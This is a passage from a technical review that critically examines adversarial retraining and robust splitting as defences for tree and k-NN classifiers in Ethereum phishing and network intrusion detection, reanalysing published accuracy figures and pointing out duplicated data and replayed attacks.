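In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, retraining made k-NN easier to fool and left forests about as robust as before. Some applied studies report much larger gains, including work on detecting phishing on Ethereum, a public blockchain. *Simple Perturbations Subvert Ethereum Phishing Transactions Detection* (2024), presented at the WISA security conference, tested whether simple changes to transaction records could hide phishing payments from a random forest, a decision tree and a k-NN classifier. It recommended adversarial training but did not test it. In 2025 the researchers added a retraining experiment, in which all three models returned to roughly their accuracy before the attack.

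That recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers seem to have tested the retrained models on the same shifts used in retraining, and the first data set probably contains several copies of each phishing record.

### Data, shifts and retraining

The first data set, Eth-PSD, has 23,472 transactions by the researchers' count, of which 15,989 are benign and 7,483 are phishing. Each record gives the sender, the recipient, the amount of ether, the time, the block height (the number of the block containing the transaction) and any extra data attached. The second data set has 71,250 transactions, of which 57,000 are benign, 11,143 are scams, 3,106 are phishing and one is a fake coin offering. It also records transaction fees, known as gas. The researchers trained on 80% of each data set and tested on the rest.

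On the first data set they changed one feature at a time:

- They moved every timestamp forward by 5, 15 or 30 minutes, 1 hour or 24 hours.
- They changed every transaction's value by 1%, either uniformly or by a random proportion.
- They replaced sender or recipient addresses with others from the data.

These shifts do not depend on the model, whereas the attacks in the benchmark search for the change that fools a particular classifier. The shifts therefore test a model's performance under one fixed disturbance.

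On the second data set the researchers also ran targeted attacks on the benign, phishing and scam classes. Some followed simple rules, such as replacing the addresses and value of a phishing transaction. Others used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves each feature by a fixed step in the direction that raises the model's error.

The researchers then retrained each model on the original and altered transactions together and tested it on both. They retrained against timestamp and value shifts but not address changes on the first data set, and against targeted but not untargeted attacks on the second.

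### Accuracy before and after retraining

The table gives accuracy on the first data set. The last column is calculated from the two clean columns.

| Shift | Model | Clean, before retraining | Shifted, before retraining | Shifted, after retraining | Clean, after retraining | Clean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp, 24 hours | Forest | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Timestamp, 24 hours | Tree | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
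| Timestamp, 24 hours | k-NN | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| Value, uniform | Forest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Value, uniform | Tree | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Value, uniform | k-NN | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.02 |

When timestamps are shifted, k-NN gains the most from retraining (0.11), followed by the tree (0.04) and the forest (0.03). When values are shifted, the forest gains 0.30, the tree 0.29 and k-NN 0.02. Each model recovers about what it lost to the shift, so these differences reflect the choice of shift and do not show that one kind of model learns more from retraining than another.

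Accuracy understates the damage from the value shift. Before retraining, the forest labelled 23,353 of the 23,472 shifted transactions as benign and caught about 2% of the phishing ones. Its accuracy was still 0.69, because 68% of the transactions are benign and labelling every one benign would score 0.68. The tree did no better, although the researchers give its detection rate as 0.01% in their text and 2% in their table. That table also swaps the benign and phishing columns for precision and recall. If the columns were correct as printed, the forest would have flagged nearly everything as phishing, and its accuracy would be about 0.33 instead of 0.69.

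The 24-hour shift did less harm. The share of phishing transactions caught fell from 1.00 to 0.86 for the forest, 0.88 for the tree and 0.62 for k-NN. After retraining, the share was 1.00 for all three models on both shifted and unshifted data.

None of the models lost clean accuracy, and k-NN gained a little. Part of that could be rounding, because the later tables in *Simple Perturbations Subvert Ethereum Phishing Transactions Detection* cut off digits, turning the forest's 98.82% into 0.98. But k-NN also raised fewer false alarms on clean data after retraining, with precision rising from 0.85 to 0.88 in the timestamp experiment and from 0.89 to 0.93 in the value experiment. One possible reason in the value experiment is that a 1% change leaves each altered copy very close to its original, so the k nearest neighbours include only about half as many distinct transactions. This has much the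 same effect as choosing a smaller k.

### Why a value shift fools trees and a time shift fools k-NN

The researchers attribute the tree and forest results to split thresholds, and say the single tree is more sensitive to abrupt shifts than the forest. They attribute k-NN's losses on timestamps to its sensitivity to the data's distribution in the input space.

The tables don't show that the tree was more sensitive than the forest, though the threshold explanation is plausible. Both models fell to 0.69, and the forest labelled slightly more transactions benign (23,353 against the tree's 23,294). Averaging many trees does not help if most of them rely on the same threshold.

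Random proportional changes to transaction values left every model's accuracy unchanged, while the uniform change ruined the accuracy of both tree models. If the uniform change had raised each value by 1%, both kinds of shift would have moved values by similar amounts, and neither would have changed a value of zero. It seems more likely that the researchers added the same amount to every transaction. This is an inference, as is the following example.

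Suppose all phishing transactions have a value of 0 ether, all benign ones have 0.02 or more, and the tree splits at 0.01. Adding 0.015 to every value puts each phishing transaction above the threshold, so the tree classifies them all as benign. A random change of up to 1% would not move any transaction across the threshold. For k-NN, adding 0.015 changes the distance to any stored transaction by at most 0.015, which hardly matters when the other features differ by much more. The real k-NN results are consistent with this, since the uniform shift only changed the number of benign predictions from 15,192 to 15,193.

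With the shifted copies added, the training data has phishing samples at 0 and 0.015 and benign samples from 0.02 upwards. The retrained tree splits at 0.0175 and classifies every original and shifted sample correctly. An attacker who adds 0.02 evades detection again.

Two of the researchers, Alghuried and Mohaisen, later examined the same data source in *Phishing in Wonderland* (2026) and reported a correlation of only −0.01 between value and class. Value can still be useful to a tree, because a narrow band of values may separate the classes even when larger amounts are no more suspicious than smaller ones. Such a feature is also easy to exploit, because a small change in value moves the whole band across a threshold.

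Their results also suggest a simpler defence for decision trees, which is to leave out value. A tree that used only sender, block height and time had an accuracy of 0.97, and adding value did not change this. Leaving value out would protect such a tree against value shifts of every size without measurably lowering its clean accuracy. Adding value to the same three features did raise k-NN's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.97, but the uniform shift did not hurt k-NN.

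The timestamp results fit the idea that distance matters. The accuracy of k-NN fell as the shift grew, from 94.45% with no shift to 93.44% at 5 minutes, 89.97% at an hour and 83.42% at a day. Alghuried and Mohaisen describe phishing as clustered in time, so a shift of a day takes a transaction out of its cluster. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between timestamp and block height. Because the shift changes only the timestamp, a tree can still find the cluster by block height, whereas k-NN includes the time difference in every distance. The effect on k-NN depends on how the features are scaled.

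This explanation does not hold for the second data set. There, a timestamp shift lowered all three models from 0.99 to 0.80, so k-NN did no worse than the others, although those records also include the block number.

The timestamp attack is also unrealistic. A transaction takes its timestamp from the block that records it, so one sent a day later would also have a block number several thousand higher. Shifting the timestamp alone produces a record that could not occur on the blockchain. Retraining a model on such records may not help it against a phisher who waits a day.

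### Address changes

The researchers' text and tables disagree most clearly on addresses. The text calls k-NN the most affected model. These are the accuracies on the first data set when the researchers changed the address in all 23,472 transactions:

| Address changed | Forest | Tree | k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Sender | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Recipient | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

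k-NN has the lowest accuracy after the sender change, but it also started lowest. The forest lost the most in both cases, 0.12 and 0.15, compared with 0.09 and 0.01 for k-NN. With new recipient addresses, the forest caught only 51% of phishing transactions, the tree 83% and k-NN 93%. The researchers' general conclusion that the forest is the most resistant of the three therefore holds for timestamps but not for addresses, and not for the uniform value shift either.

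This may be because many of the forest's trees have to use an address, while a single tree can ignore addresses. In the earlier example, trees in the forest had to use the fragile feature A in the same way.

The address results matter because a phisher can create new addresses cheaply, an ability that Alghuried and Mohaisen include in their description of a realistic attacker. On the second data set, the accuracy of all three models fell to 80.22% on addresses they had never seen. Benign transactions make up the same share of that test set (11,431 of 14,250), so every model labelled everything benign and caught no phishing or scams. Yet the researchers list addresses among the features least affected by attacks, and they report no retraining against this shift. Retraining on random addresses would probably teach a model to rely less on them, but how much clean accuracy would fall is unknown.

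### What the targeted-attack figures measure

The second data set shows the largest changes in accuracy. The random forest's reported accuracy on phishing transactions falls from 0.96 to 0.01 under a rule-based attack and rises to 0.99 after retraining, but these three figures measure different things.

The first is the share of phishing transactions that the forest classified correctly. The second is the share of all test transactions that it labelled as phishing. Under attack, the forest labelled 187 of the 14,250 test transactions as phishing, or 1.31%, which is the accuracy that the 2024 paper reports. The same calculation reproduces all nine reported figures, for three models and three classes, to two decimal places. The three figures for each model add up to about 100% because each is a share of all test transactions. By this measure a perfect classifier would score only 4.4% on phishing,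 because just 629 of the test transactions are phishing.

The researchers also published how many transactions of each class changed label, which is enough to work out the share of each class the models still classified correctly. The table gives percentages, with the last column calculated from those counts.

| Class | Model | Correct before attack | Reported under attack | Correct under attack (calculated) |
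|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Forest | 96.34 | 1.31 | 30 |
| Phishing | Tree | 96.98 | 1.18 | 25 |
| Phishing | k-NN | 41.49 | 2.15 | 37 |
| Scams | Forest | 99.50 | 14.27 | 87 |
| Scams | Tree | 98.68 | 14.16 | 85 |
| Scams | k-NN | 67.06 | 7.60 | 44 |

Under the attack, the decision tree and random forest still miss at least 70% of phishing transactions, but they keep most of their ability to detect scams. k-NN, which was already poor at detecting phishing, loses only about 5 points on it. The attack has little effect on benign transactions. The forest misclassified 5 out of 11,431, although its reported accuracy on them dropped to 0.84.

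The figure after retraining appears to be overall accuracy across all classes. For k-NN it is 0.98 in the phishing test, but according to the same table, the retrained model labelled 9.70% of phishing transactions as benign and 8.11% as scams, misclassifying about 18% of them (112 of 629). These errors barely lower overall accuracy because phishing makes up so little of the test set. In the same test, the retrained forest made no errors on phishing, and the tree labelled 1.75% of phishing transactions as benign. In the test aimed at scams, k-NN labelled 2.69% of scams as benign and 1.14% as phishing, and even the forest labelled 4.77% of phishing transactions as scams.

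Overall accuracy allows a fairer comparison. By the published counts, the forest classified about 95% of transactions correctly under the rule-based attack, the tree 94% and k-NN 87%. After retraining, they reached 99%, 99% and 98%. Retraining therefore coincided with an improvement of 4 to 11 points, not a recovery from near zero.

It is also unclear how much of the k-NN improvement came from adversarial samples. In this experiment, k-NN caught 41% of phishing transactions before any attack and 82% after retraining. Recovery from the attack alone cannot explain a rate twice the original. In other experiments on the same data set, k-NN's clean detection rates were 51%, 76% and 87%. Those experiments presumably used different features, so part of the gain could come from a change of features between the two measurements.

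It is also unclear which attacks the retraining results apply to, because the caption attributes them to FGSM samples while the text compares them with the losses from the rule-based attacks.

### An attack that needs a gradient

FGSM computes an altered sample as x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J), where ∇J is the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input and ε is the step size. For all three models that gradient is zero almost everywhere, so applying FGSM directly to them would leave the transaction unchanged.

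The features clearly did change, because the decision tree's overall accuracy fell from 99.64% to 9.54% in the test aimed at benign transactions. The researchers must have taken the direction of the shift from another model or an approximation, but they name neither a substitute model nor a step size. Readers therefore can't tell how strong the attack was, or whether a better substitute would have lowered the random forest's overall accuracy below 94.62%.

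The tree's collapse would also help a phisher less than the drop in accuracy suggests, because the tree still caught about 72% of phishing transactions. It recognised only 2% of benign ones, so the attack mostly caused false alarms. One bar chart shows the tree's accuracy in this test as 0.95, probably a typo for 0.095, since a model that misclassifies 98% of benign transactions cannot be 95% accurate. By contrast, k-NN detected no phishing, and its accuracy fell from 90.15% to 80.22%, which is again the share of benign transactions.

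The choice of substitute model also matters for retraining. A simple linear substitute would shift many transactions of one class by the same amount in the same direction. A retrained model could then learn to identify the class from that shift, and so score well on samples altered this way without being any harder to fool with others. The published description is not detailed enough to check this.

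### Repeated records and replayed shifts

For the first data set, the counts in every results table add up to 23,472, the total number of transactions. A 20% test set would hold only about 4,700. One explanation is that the researchers tested the models on the whole data set, including the 80% used for training.

A better explanation for the numbers is that the supposed full data set of 23,472 records may be the test portion of a larger one. Alghuried and Mohaisen report that Eth-PSD's creators duplicated phishing records to balance the classes, raising their number from 5,448 to 38,143, alongside 79,216 benign records. A fifth of the resulting 117,359 records, rounded up, is 23,472. However, a random fifth would contain about 7,629 phishing records, and the data set has 7,483, a somewhat larger gap than chance usually produces.

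On this reading, each phishing record appears about seven times. The chance that all six other copies of a test record also fall in the test set is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000, so nearly every phishing record in the test set has a copy in the training set. This would explain why all three models caught every phishing transaction before the attack while making errors on benign ones. It would also explain why Alghuried and Mohaisen found a detection rate of 1.00 for their tree with several combinations of features under cross-validation, which can put copies of the same record in both the training and test sets. When they removed the duplicates, the F1 score, a combined measure of missed phishing and false alarms, dropped by about 18%.

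Either explanation undermines the retraining result. The timestamp and value shifts hardly affected benign transactions, so the drop in performance and the recovery come almost entirely from phishing records, which the model had probably already seen. When the researchers shift a training record and its duplicate in the test set by the same 24 hours, the two remain identical. A retrained k-NN model then only has to look up a stored copy, and a deep tree only has to send the record to the leaf its copy reached in training. Any loss of clean accuracy is just as hard to judge, because a model that has memorised a record will seldom misclassify it after training on more data.

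The second data set has no known duplication problem, and its test counts match a proper 80-20 split. The main weakness of the experiment on it is that the attacks appear to be replayed. The researchers describe generating altered samples with their existing attack functions, retraining, and testing on the original and modified sets, but they describe no new attack against the retrained models. A fully grown tree or a 1-NN classifier can score perfectly on replayed samples and still have lower robust accuracy than before retraining, as in the seven-point example.

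The retrained models did equally well on all five timestamp shifts, from 5 minutes to 24 hours. If they were trained only on the 24-hour shift, this would suggest that they could handle shifts they had not seen. But the researchers do not state whether each model was trained on one shift or on all five. If it was all five, the models were again tested only on shifts they had seen in training.

A new attack on the retrained model would take little compute on this data. For each phishing transaction, the tester could try many delays and amounts within a fixed range, change the block number to match the timestamp, and keep any combination that the model labels benign. Keeping all copies of a record in either the training set or the test set would remove the other source of inflated scores.

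## Retraining results in intrusion and malware detection

Intrusion detectors look for signs of an attack in network traffic or in readings from industrial equipment, and many of them are decision trees or random forests. Researchers who retrain them usually report better scores under adversarial attack, as with the Ethereum detectors. But few have retrained more than one of the three model types on the same data, and none of the studies below computed new attacks against a retrained tree, forest or k-NN model.

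Two of the reported gains from retraining are losses caused by attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* (Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of attacks and defences in industrial systems. Its section on defences reports that retraining recovered about 6% for a random forest and 11% for J48, a decision tree from the Weka software, but its section on attacks gives the same two numbers as accuracy lost. The section on attacks is nearly right, except that the losses were in F1 rather than accuracy. The original experiment, *Adversarial attacks on machine learning cybersecurity defences in Industrial Control Systems* (Anthi, Williams and colleagues, 2021), found drops of 6 and 11 points in F1 before any retraining.

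### The power-grid experiment

Anthi and colleagues used records with 128 features each from a scaled-down power grid. They trained a random forest and an unpruned J48 tree on 13,725 benign and 13,725 malicious records. They published prediction counts for 8,989 benign and 3,596 malicious test records.

The attack, JSMA (Jacobian-based saliency map attack), uses a neural network's gradients to find the features that most affect its output, and keeps changing them until the network gives the wrong answer. Two settings control how far each feature moves and how many features move. Anthi and colleagues ran JSMA on a neural network and passed the altered records to the forest and the tree. They altered only malicious records, as an intruder would.

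Both models were weak before the attack. On the test set, the forest had a weighted F1 (the average of each class's F1, weighted by class size) of 0.61, and J48 had 0.60. A model that labelled every test record benign would also score 0.60. In cross-validation on the training data, the forest had scored 0.94 and J48 0.87. A random split should not produce such a gap, and Anthi and colleagues do not explain it.

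At the worst settings, the attack lowered F1 to 0.55 for the forest and 0.49 for J48. Much of the damage does not show in F1, because 71% of the test records are benign and the attack does not alter them. According to the published counts, the share of malicious records caught fell from 56% to 34% for the forest and from 54% to 27% for J48. These before-and-after figures assume that one table's headings are swapped, because otherwise the benign counts, which the attack cannot change, do not match. At many other settings, the attack raised the forest's F1.

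Anthi and colleagues retrained each model on its original training data plus 10% of the altered records from a setting that had badly hurt its performance. Each sample had about 360 records, or 1.3% of the enlarged training set. They tested the retrained models on records altered with the other settings and averaged the results over ten samples. The best F1 after retraining was 0.76 for the forest and 0.80 for J48, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 at the best settings before retraining.

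The retrained models had an unfair advantage in this test because the records added for retraining were altered copies of test records, and the test included the same records altered with other settings. Such copies can be almost identical. In Anthi and colleagues' example, all five listed features of a malicious record have the same values at the low and medium settings.

The retrained models' weighted F1 scores, 0.76 for the random forest and 0.80 for J48, also seem too high for this test set. If both models caught every malicious record and made the same false alarms as before, they would score 0.71 and 0.74. Fewer false alarms would raise those scores, but adding malicious records to the training data would not obviously reduce false alarms.

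A possible explanation is in the study's preprint, where Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020) added 20% of the altered records and tested on 8,989 benign and 22,362 malicious records, a very different mix. They reported the same retrained scores, 0.76 and 0.80. On that test set, a forest and a J48 tree would get exactly these scores if they caught every malicious record and kept their old false alarms. The published version therefore probably repeats the preprint's scores. If so, the retrained models caught nearly every altered record, but the forest also flagged about 68% of benign records and J48 about 59%.

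### Retraining scores side by side

Only one other study here retrained more than one of the three model types, and it combined them into a single detector. In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026) fed the predictions of seven models, including a random forest, a decision tree and k-NN, into a final model that classifies the traffic. If that model labels traffic benign, an autoencoder (a neural network trained to reproduce benign traffic) checks it again and flags whatever it reproduces badly.

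The researchers used two attacks. The first ran FGSM, a single-step gradient attack, on a neural network. The second used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network alters malicious traffic while another learns to tell the result from benign traffic. Both attacks changed only the features that the researchers considered changeable.

The table gives F1 scores from Anthi and colleagues' study and the percentage of malicious traffic detected from Soltani and colleagues' study. For the power grid, it shows the range of scores across attack settings before retraining and the best reported scores after retraining.

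| Study and model | Data | Attack | Attacked samples added | Clean, before → after | Under attack, before → after | Attack on the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthi and colleagues, preprint, forest | Power grid | JSMA | 20% of altered test records | 0.67 → missing | 0.51 to 0.74 → 0.76 | Replayed |
| Anthi and colleagues, preprint, J48 | Power grid | JSMA | 20% of altered test records | 0.66 → missing | 0.46 to 0.69 → 0.80 | Replayed |
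| Anthi and colleagues, published, forest | Power grid | JSMA | 10% of altered test records | 0.61 → missing | 0.55 to 0.65 → 0.76 | Replayed |
| Anthi and colleagues, published, J48 | Power grid | JSMA | 10% of altered test records | 0.60 → missing | 0.49 to 0.63 → 0.80 | Replayed |
| Soltani and colleagues, combined detector | NSL-KDD network traffic | GAN and FGSM | Missing | 77.80 → 92.99 | Missing → 87.55 (GAN), 100 (FGSM) | Not aimed at the retrained model |
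| Soltani and colleagues, combined detector | UNSW-NB15 network traffic | GAN and FGSM | Missing | 86.23 → 99.97 | Missing → 91.24 (GAN) | Not aimed at the retrained model |

The text of the preprint gives the forest's worst score as 0.57, but the score calculated from the published counts is 0.51, which matches the 16-point drop in the preprint's abstract.

The studies do not report how retraining changed any individual model's accuracy on clean data. Anthi and colleagues give only cross-validation scores after retraining (0.94 for the forest and 0.89 for J48), calculated on data that includes the altered records. Soltani and colleagues do not give separate retrained scores for the forest, tree and k-NN, so readers cannot tell which of the three improved.

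Clean detection rates improved greatly after retraining, but a detector can raise its detection rate by flagging more traffic. On unmodified UNSW-NB15 traffic, the retrained detector caught 99.97% of attacks, but its overall accuracy was only 77.71%. Almost all of its errors must therefore be false alarms, which amount to about 22% of all test records. An ordinary k-NN model without retraining had a higher F1 on the same traffic, 81.47 compared with 73.62. Soltani and colleagues attribute the detector's weaker results on this data to the autoencoder, which overrides many benign classifications. They do not report false alarms before retraining, so it is unclear how many of them retraining caused.

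They made one test harder than a plain replay by training on samples from one attack and testing on samples from the other. This checks whether the gain carries over to samples made another way, but it is not a fresh attack on the retrained model.

### Why forests look robust in some studies and collapse in others

How much retraining can recover depends on how much performance the attack removes, which varies widely across studies. The power-grid forest lost 6 points of F1. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) trained a forest on 1.2 million records of 12 classes of traffic from internet-connected devices. Its accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8% at the smallest change they tried, 0.01 standard deviations per feature. The accuracy of a neural network with six fully connected layers fell only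 from 99.06% to 95.5%.

Raj and colleagues made the altered records by attacking that neural network, then tested the forest on them. An attack on the forest itself could only have done more damage, so an unusually strong attack does not explain the forest's collapse. The network's advantage also disappeared under stronger attacks. With changes of 0.1 standard deviations and 40 attack steps, its accuracy was 28.7% and the forest's was 28.0%.

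Part of the disagreement comes from the type of attack. FGSM moves every feature at once, so a record crosses every threshold within reach in the direction of the step. JSMA changes only selected features, so a record can cross thresholds only on those features. The forest that Rajhans and Khawarev trained on network-intrusion data also held up far better under ZOO than under Square Attack.

The features also matter, because Raj and colleagues gave their models the flow ID (a label for each connection), port numbers and timestamp, all converted to numbers. These can identify an attack in the data without describing how it behaves. If the records were spread evenly over four days, for example, a hundredth of a standard deviation in the timestamp would be about 17 minutes, which could move a record out of a short attack and into a period of ordinary traffic. The problem is worse for flow IDs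 because their numbers are arbitrary. With a million different IDs, the same step covers about 2,900 of them.

The forest's errors fit this explanation. Its accuracy stayed between 26.6% and 28.0% as the adversarial changes grew tenfold in size, close to the 26.9% of test records that are benign. A model that labelled everything benign would have a weighted F1 of 0.114, and the forest's was 0.116 at the smallest change. The forest seems to have learned narrow bands of values for each kind of attack and treated everything outside them as benign. Raj and colleagues blame the sharp thresholds of trees in general. They did not train a forest without the identifying features, so their results cannot separate the two causes.

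k-NN shows a similar dependence on the attack. Before retraining, the decision tree that Soltani and colleagues tested on NSL-KDD dropped from an F1 of 78.04 to 64.10 under the GAN attack. Bagged trees, the closest model to a forest in that comparison, dropped from 78.86 to 67.39, while k-NN dropped only from 77.05 to 76.30. In the benchmark with strong attacks, by contrast, small changes were enough to fool k-NN, because the attack there searched for the weak points of the k-NN model itself.

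On UNSW-NB15, the tree's F1 rose from 57.69 to 63.18 under the GAN attack, although Soltani and colleagues describe a loss of 11.58%. An attack that only makes malicious traffic harder to recognise should not raise F1, so the attacked test set probably had a different mix of classes from the unmodified one.

### Attacks that real traffic could carry

Raj and colleagues argue that their changes are small enough that an attacker could plausibly make them, but acknowledge that the altered records would correspond to broken packets. FGSM shifts the smallest, average and largest packet length independently, although all three describe the same packets. A forest that fails on these impossible records might still work on real traffic, and retraining on them might teach it nothing useful about that traffic.

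Galli, Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues, in *Evading ML Network Intrusion Detection Systems for Modbus TCP with Problem-Space Perturbations*, avoided this problem by altering the packets themselves. They either delayed malicious packets or padded them with empty bytes, then recalculated the features from the altered traffic. Packets stayed in their original order, requests still came before responses, and no message exceeded the 260-byte limit of Modbus TCP, a protocol for controlling industrial equipment. They also removed addresses, ports, flow IDs and timestamps before training, to stop the models from memorising devices.

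The attacker in their study doesn't know the model and controls one machine, either an outside computer, an operator's console or a field device such as a controller. The table gives the share of malicious traffic each detector caught. The delays and padding are the stronger versions, which alter every malicious packet as much as the rules allow.

| Attacker controls | Model | No changes | Delays | Padding | Both |
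|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside computer | Tree | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.270 | 0.235 |
| Outside computer | Forest | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Operator's console | Tree | 0.844 | 0.271 | 0.690 | 0.779 |
| Operator's console | Forest | 0.830 | 0.216 | 0.786 | 0.823 |
| Field device | Tree | 0.905 | 0.020 | 0.108 | 0.619 |
| Field device | Forest | 0.921 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.273 |

A forest's detection rate can therefore collapse even when the model uses no identifying features and the attacker makes only changes that the protocol permits. When the attacker was the outside computer, padding took the forest from catching every attack to catching none, presumably because most of its trees relied on packet size. Galli and colleagues tried 15 combinations of attacker and alteration, including milder random alterations, and the forest caught fewer attacks than the single tree in nine of them.

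Larger changes to the traffic did not always lower detection more. For the operator's console, delays alone cut the forest's detection rate to 0.216, but delays and padding together left it at 0.823, almost as high as with no changes. The padding seems to have moved the traffic back into a region that the forest labels malicious. Retraining data made only from the combined alteration would therefore include few samples that fool the forest, and might leave it vulnerable to delays alone. Galli and colleagues did not retrain their models, so this remains a prediction.

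Their attack is realistic in most respects, but it relies on knowing when the next packet will arrive. They edited recorded traffic, so they already had that time and used it to set the longest possible delay. An attacker on a live network would have to predict it, which is easier on industrial networks than elsewhere because their devices exchange messages on fixed schedules.

Few studies impose such constraints. Of the 28 attack studies that Alsaidlani and colleagues reviewed, half consider only attackers with full knowledge of the model, and 21% consider only attackers with no knowledge of it. They advise treating full-knowledge results as an upper limit on a detector's vulnerability.

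### Evasion and poisoning

All the attacks described so far are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters a sample to get it past a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns the wrong boundaries. Adversarial retraining defends against evasion and relies on correct labels, but poisoning can make those labels wrong.

The seven-point example shows the difficulty. Suppose a poisoner relabels the class 0 sample at 0.30 as class 1. The tree now splits at 0.25 and misclassifies genuine class 0 cases at 0.30. With a perturbation budget of 0.06, retraining adds a copy of the sample at 0.20, shifted to 0.26 with the correct label, and a copy of the poisoned sample, shifted to 0.24 with the false label. A one-split tree moves its threshold only to 0.28, so it still misclassifies genuine cases at 0.30.

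In *FortiNIDS*, Alajaji (2025) tested retraining as a defence against poisoning on 37,000 records of normal traffic and denial-of-service attacks. A random forest and a gradient-boosted tree model were each more than 99% accurate on clean data. Label poisoning marked 30% of the benign training samples as malicious, selected by the model's confidence. Random poisoning added noise to half of the training samples, shifted their features, and changed up to 90% of their labels.

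Alajaji compared adversarial retraining with another defence, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI). The retraining ran for three rounds with samples from gradient attacks. RONI removes training samples that lower accuracy on separate validation data by more than 1%. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Poisoning | Poisoned | After adversarial retraining | After RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
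| Forest | Labels | 91.83 | No recovery | 96.78 |
| Forest | Random | 90.59 | about 99.55 | 95.88 |
| Gradient boosting | Labels | 87.7 | 96.4 | above 94.6 |
| Gradient boosting | Random | 91.7 | 96.5 | nearly 96 |

The forest did not recover from label poisoning after retraining, and it still raised false alarms on more than 70% of benign traffic. RONI cut this to under 7%. Alajaji attributes the failure to retraining on false labels, which reinforces the mistake, as in the seven-point example. That does not explain why gradient boosting recovered from the same kind of poisoning. One possible reason is that boosted trees are usually shallow and cannot isolate individual mislabelled samples, while the trees in a forest usually grow until they fit every label. Choosing the samples by confidence may also have put the false labels close together, where they could win the forest's majority vote.

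These figures come from several runs with inconsistent results. Label poisoning raised the forest's false alarms to just over 20% in one comparison and to 71.8% in another. A 71.8% rate would limit the forest's accuracy to about 77%, well below the 91.83% in the table. The boosted model's accuracy under random poisoning was 91.7% in the retraining experiment but already 95.50% in the RONI experiment, so RONI added almost nothing.

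The forest may have recovered from random poisoning because its retraining data included the clean data set. Alajaji describes retraining as combining the adversarial samples with that set, and a defender who still has clean data can recover by training on it, with or without adversarial samples. The three rounds of retraining also roughly doubled the training time, from 23.4 to 49.1 minutes.

### Malware and working systems

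There is less evidence on malware. Bostani and colleagues retrained a soft decision tree in their Android study. Alsaidlani and colleagues describe another study, in which retraining on selected samples raised accuracy from 71.0% to 86.08%, but the model began to overfit once attacked samples made up more than 65% of the training data. Neither study compares a random forest, an ordinary decision tree and k-NN.

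The intrusion studies that retrained their models used recorded data, so they do not show how a retrained detector performs on a working network, where traffic changes and attackers can respond. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) came closer to working conditions in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, which used a working water-treatment testbed. Their model, trained with JSMA samples, was 95% accurate on data from real attacks kept out of training. This tests whether altered samples help a detector recognise new attacks, not whether it can withstand an attacker who alters traffic to fool it. Alsaidlani and colleagues point out that the study gives no comparable figures for how much the attack reduced accuracy or how much the defence restored.

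They also describe an attack by researchers on a water tank with real industrial controllers. The altered packets had to obey the protocol and keep their harmful content. They evaded a detector built from several models in 21% of cases for injected commands, 81% for misused function codes and 100% for reconnaissance, in which an intruder only gathers information. The physical effects included surges in the water level and a controller shutdown.

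## Changing the split rule or the training set instead of adding samples

Adversarial retraining adds training data and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. Robust splitting changes how a tree chooses its thresholds, and adversarial pruning deletes training samples. Yang and colleagues tested both on the nine data sets they had used for retraining, so their results give an idea of how much more robustness was possible than retraining achieved. Both defences usually reduce clean accuracy somewhat, by an amount that depends heavily on the perturbation budget.

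### Scoring each split under attack

An ordinary tree scores a split by where the samples are, and robust splitting scores it by where an attacker could move them. Chen and colleagues write the choice of feature j and threshold t as

(j*, t*) = arg max over j, t of [ min over I′ of S(j, t, I′) ]

S is the gain from the split, such as the drop in impurity. I′ is any version of the node's samples in which each feature has moved by at most ε. The inner minimum is the gain that remains after the most damaging attack, and the outer maximum selects the split where this remaining gain is largest.

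Chen and colleagues call the samples within ε of the threshold the ambiguity set, since only these can cross it. The m samples in this set can be divided between the two sides in 2ᵐ ways, and finding the worst one is NP-hard in general. For single trees, their algorithm approximates the worst case by placing the ambiguous samples so that the shares of the two classes that go left are as equal as possible, because a split gains nothing when these shares are equal. For boosted trees, it compares only four arrangements: no sample moves, all ambiguous samples go left, all go right, or all change sides.

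The scores below are Gini impurities for the seven points with ε = 0.10. Lower is better, and the attacker tries to raise them.

| Threshold | Samples that could cross | Ordinary score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.381 | 0.490 |
| 0.25 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.229 | 0.486 |
| 0.325 | 0.30, 0.35 | 0 | 0.405 |
| 0.525 | none | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 0.75 | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.343 | 0.429 |
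| 0.85 | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.429 | 0.490 |

If the tree splits at 0.325, the attacker can move the samples at 0.30 and 0.35 across the threshold, which turns a perfect split into a poor one. No sample is close enough to 0.525 for the attacker to do this, so the robust tree splits there instead. It misclassifies the sample at 0.35, and its clean and robust accuracy are both 6/7.

A robust tree can also stop growing sooner. The left side of the 0.525 split holds three class 0 samples and the one at 0.35. For each remaining cut, the attacker can push every sample to the same side, so the worst-case gain is zero. A tree that requires some gain from each split therefore stops there and keeps its 6/7, whereas the retrained tree without a depth limit kept splitting and dropped to 4/7.

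### Gains and costs of robust splitting

Chen and colleagues measured the average smallest change that fools each model, using the exact attack. The table sets it beside clean accuracy.

| Model | Data | Clean accuracy, ordinary → robust | Attack distance, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Breast cancer | 0.942 → 0.948 | 0.173 → 0.463 |
| Tree | Diabetes | 0.747 → 0.688 | 0.060 → 0.203 |
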